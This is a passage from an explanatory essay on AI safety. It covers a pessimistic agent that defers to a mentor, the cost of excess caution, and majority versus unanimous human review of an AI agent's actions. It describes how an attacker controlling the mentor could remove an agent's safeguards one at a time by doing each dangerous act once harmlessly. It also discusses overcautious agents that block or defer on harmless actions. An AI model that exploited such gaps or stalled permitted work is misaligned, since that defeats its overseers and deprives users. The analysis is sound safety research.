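The theorem does not restrict what the mentor does. Suppose the event is switching off a safety alarm. A careless mentor switches it off once, nothing bad happens, and the next reward is as high as usual. That reward refutes the special theory, so the agent no longer has this reason to leave the alarm on. Cohen and Hutter note that their result prevents a catastrophe only if people trust the mentor not to cause it. An attacker who controlled the mentor could remove these protections one at a time by doing each dangerous thing once in circumstances where it is harmless.

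### Assuming an adversary where there is none

Too much suspicion can also cause problems. The chance that Cohen and Hutter's agent causes a given new event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial weight on the special theory. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Such an agent takes a vast number of pessimistic theories seriously, including some in which harmless actions end in disaster. It may have to leave many decisions to the mentor until experience rules those theories out. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks the mentor less and less often, but they can't say how long this takes. They also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

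Designers who guard against an adversary may throw away useful advice. In the guessing game with Carole, someone who prepares for the worst placement of lies would give up at a lie rate of 40%, although random lies at that rate can be overcome by asking more questions. Gupta and Joshi review a similar study, in which a model trained on its own majority answers with help from an automatic checker. Only 25–39% of the answers the checker approved were right, but giving them extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the checker didn't approve made the results worse.

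Suppose five people review an AI agent's proposed actions, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. One action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of every million proposed actions, following the majority lets through about nine dangerous ones and blocks about 8,600 safe ones. Someone who suspects that up to four reviewers may be corrupt has to require all five to approve, which lets almost no dangerous actions through but blocks about 409,000 safe ones. If the reviewers' errors really are random, unanimity blocks about 47,000 more safe actions for each additional dangerous one it stops, which could be worth it for launching a missile but not for sending an email.
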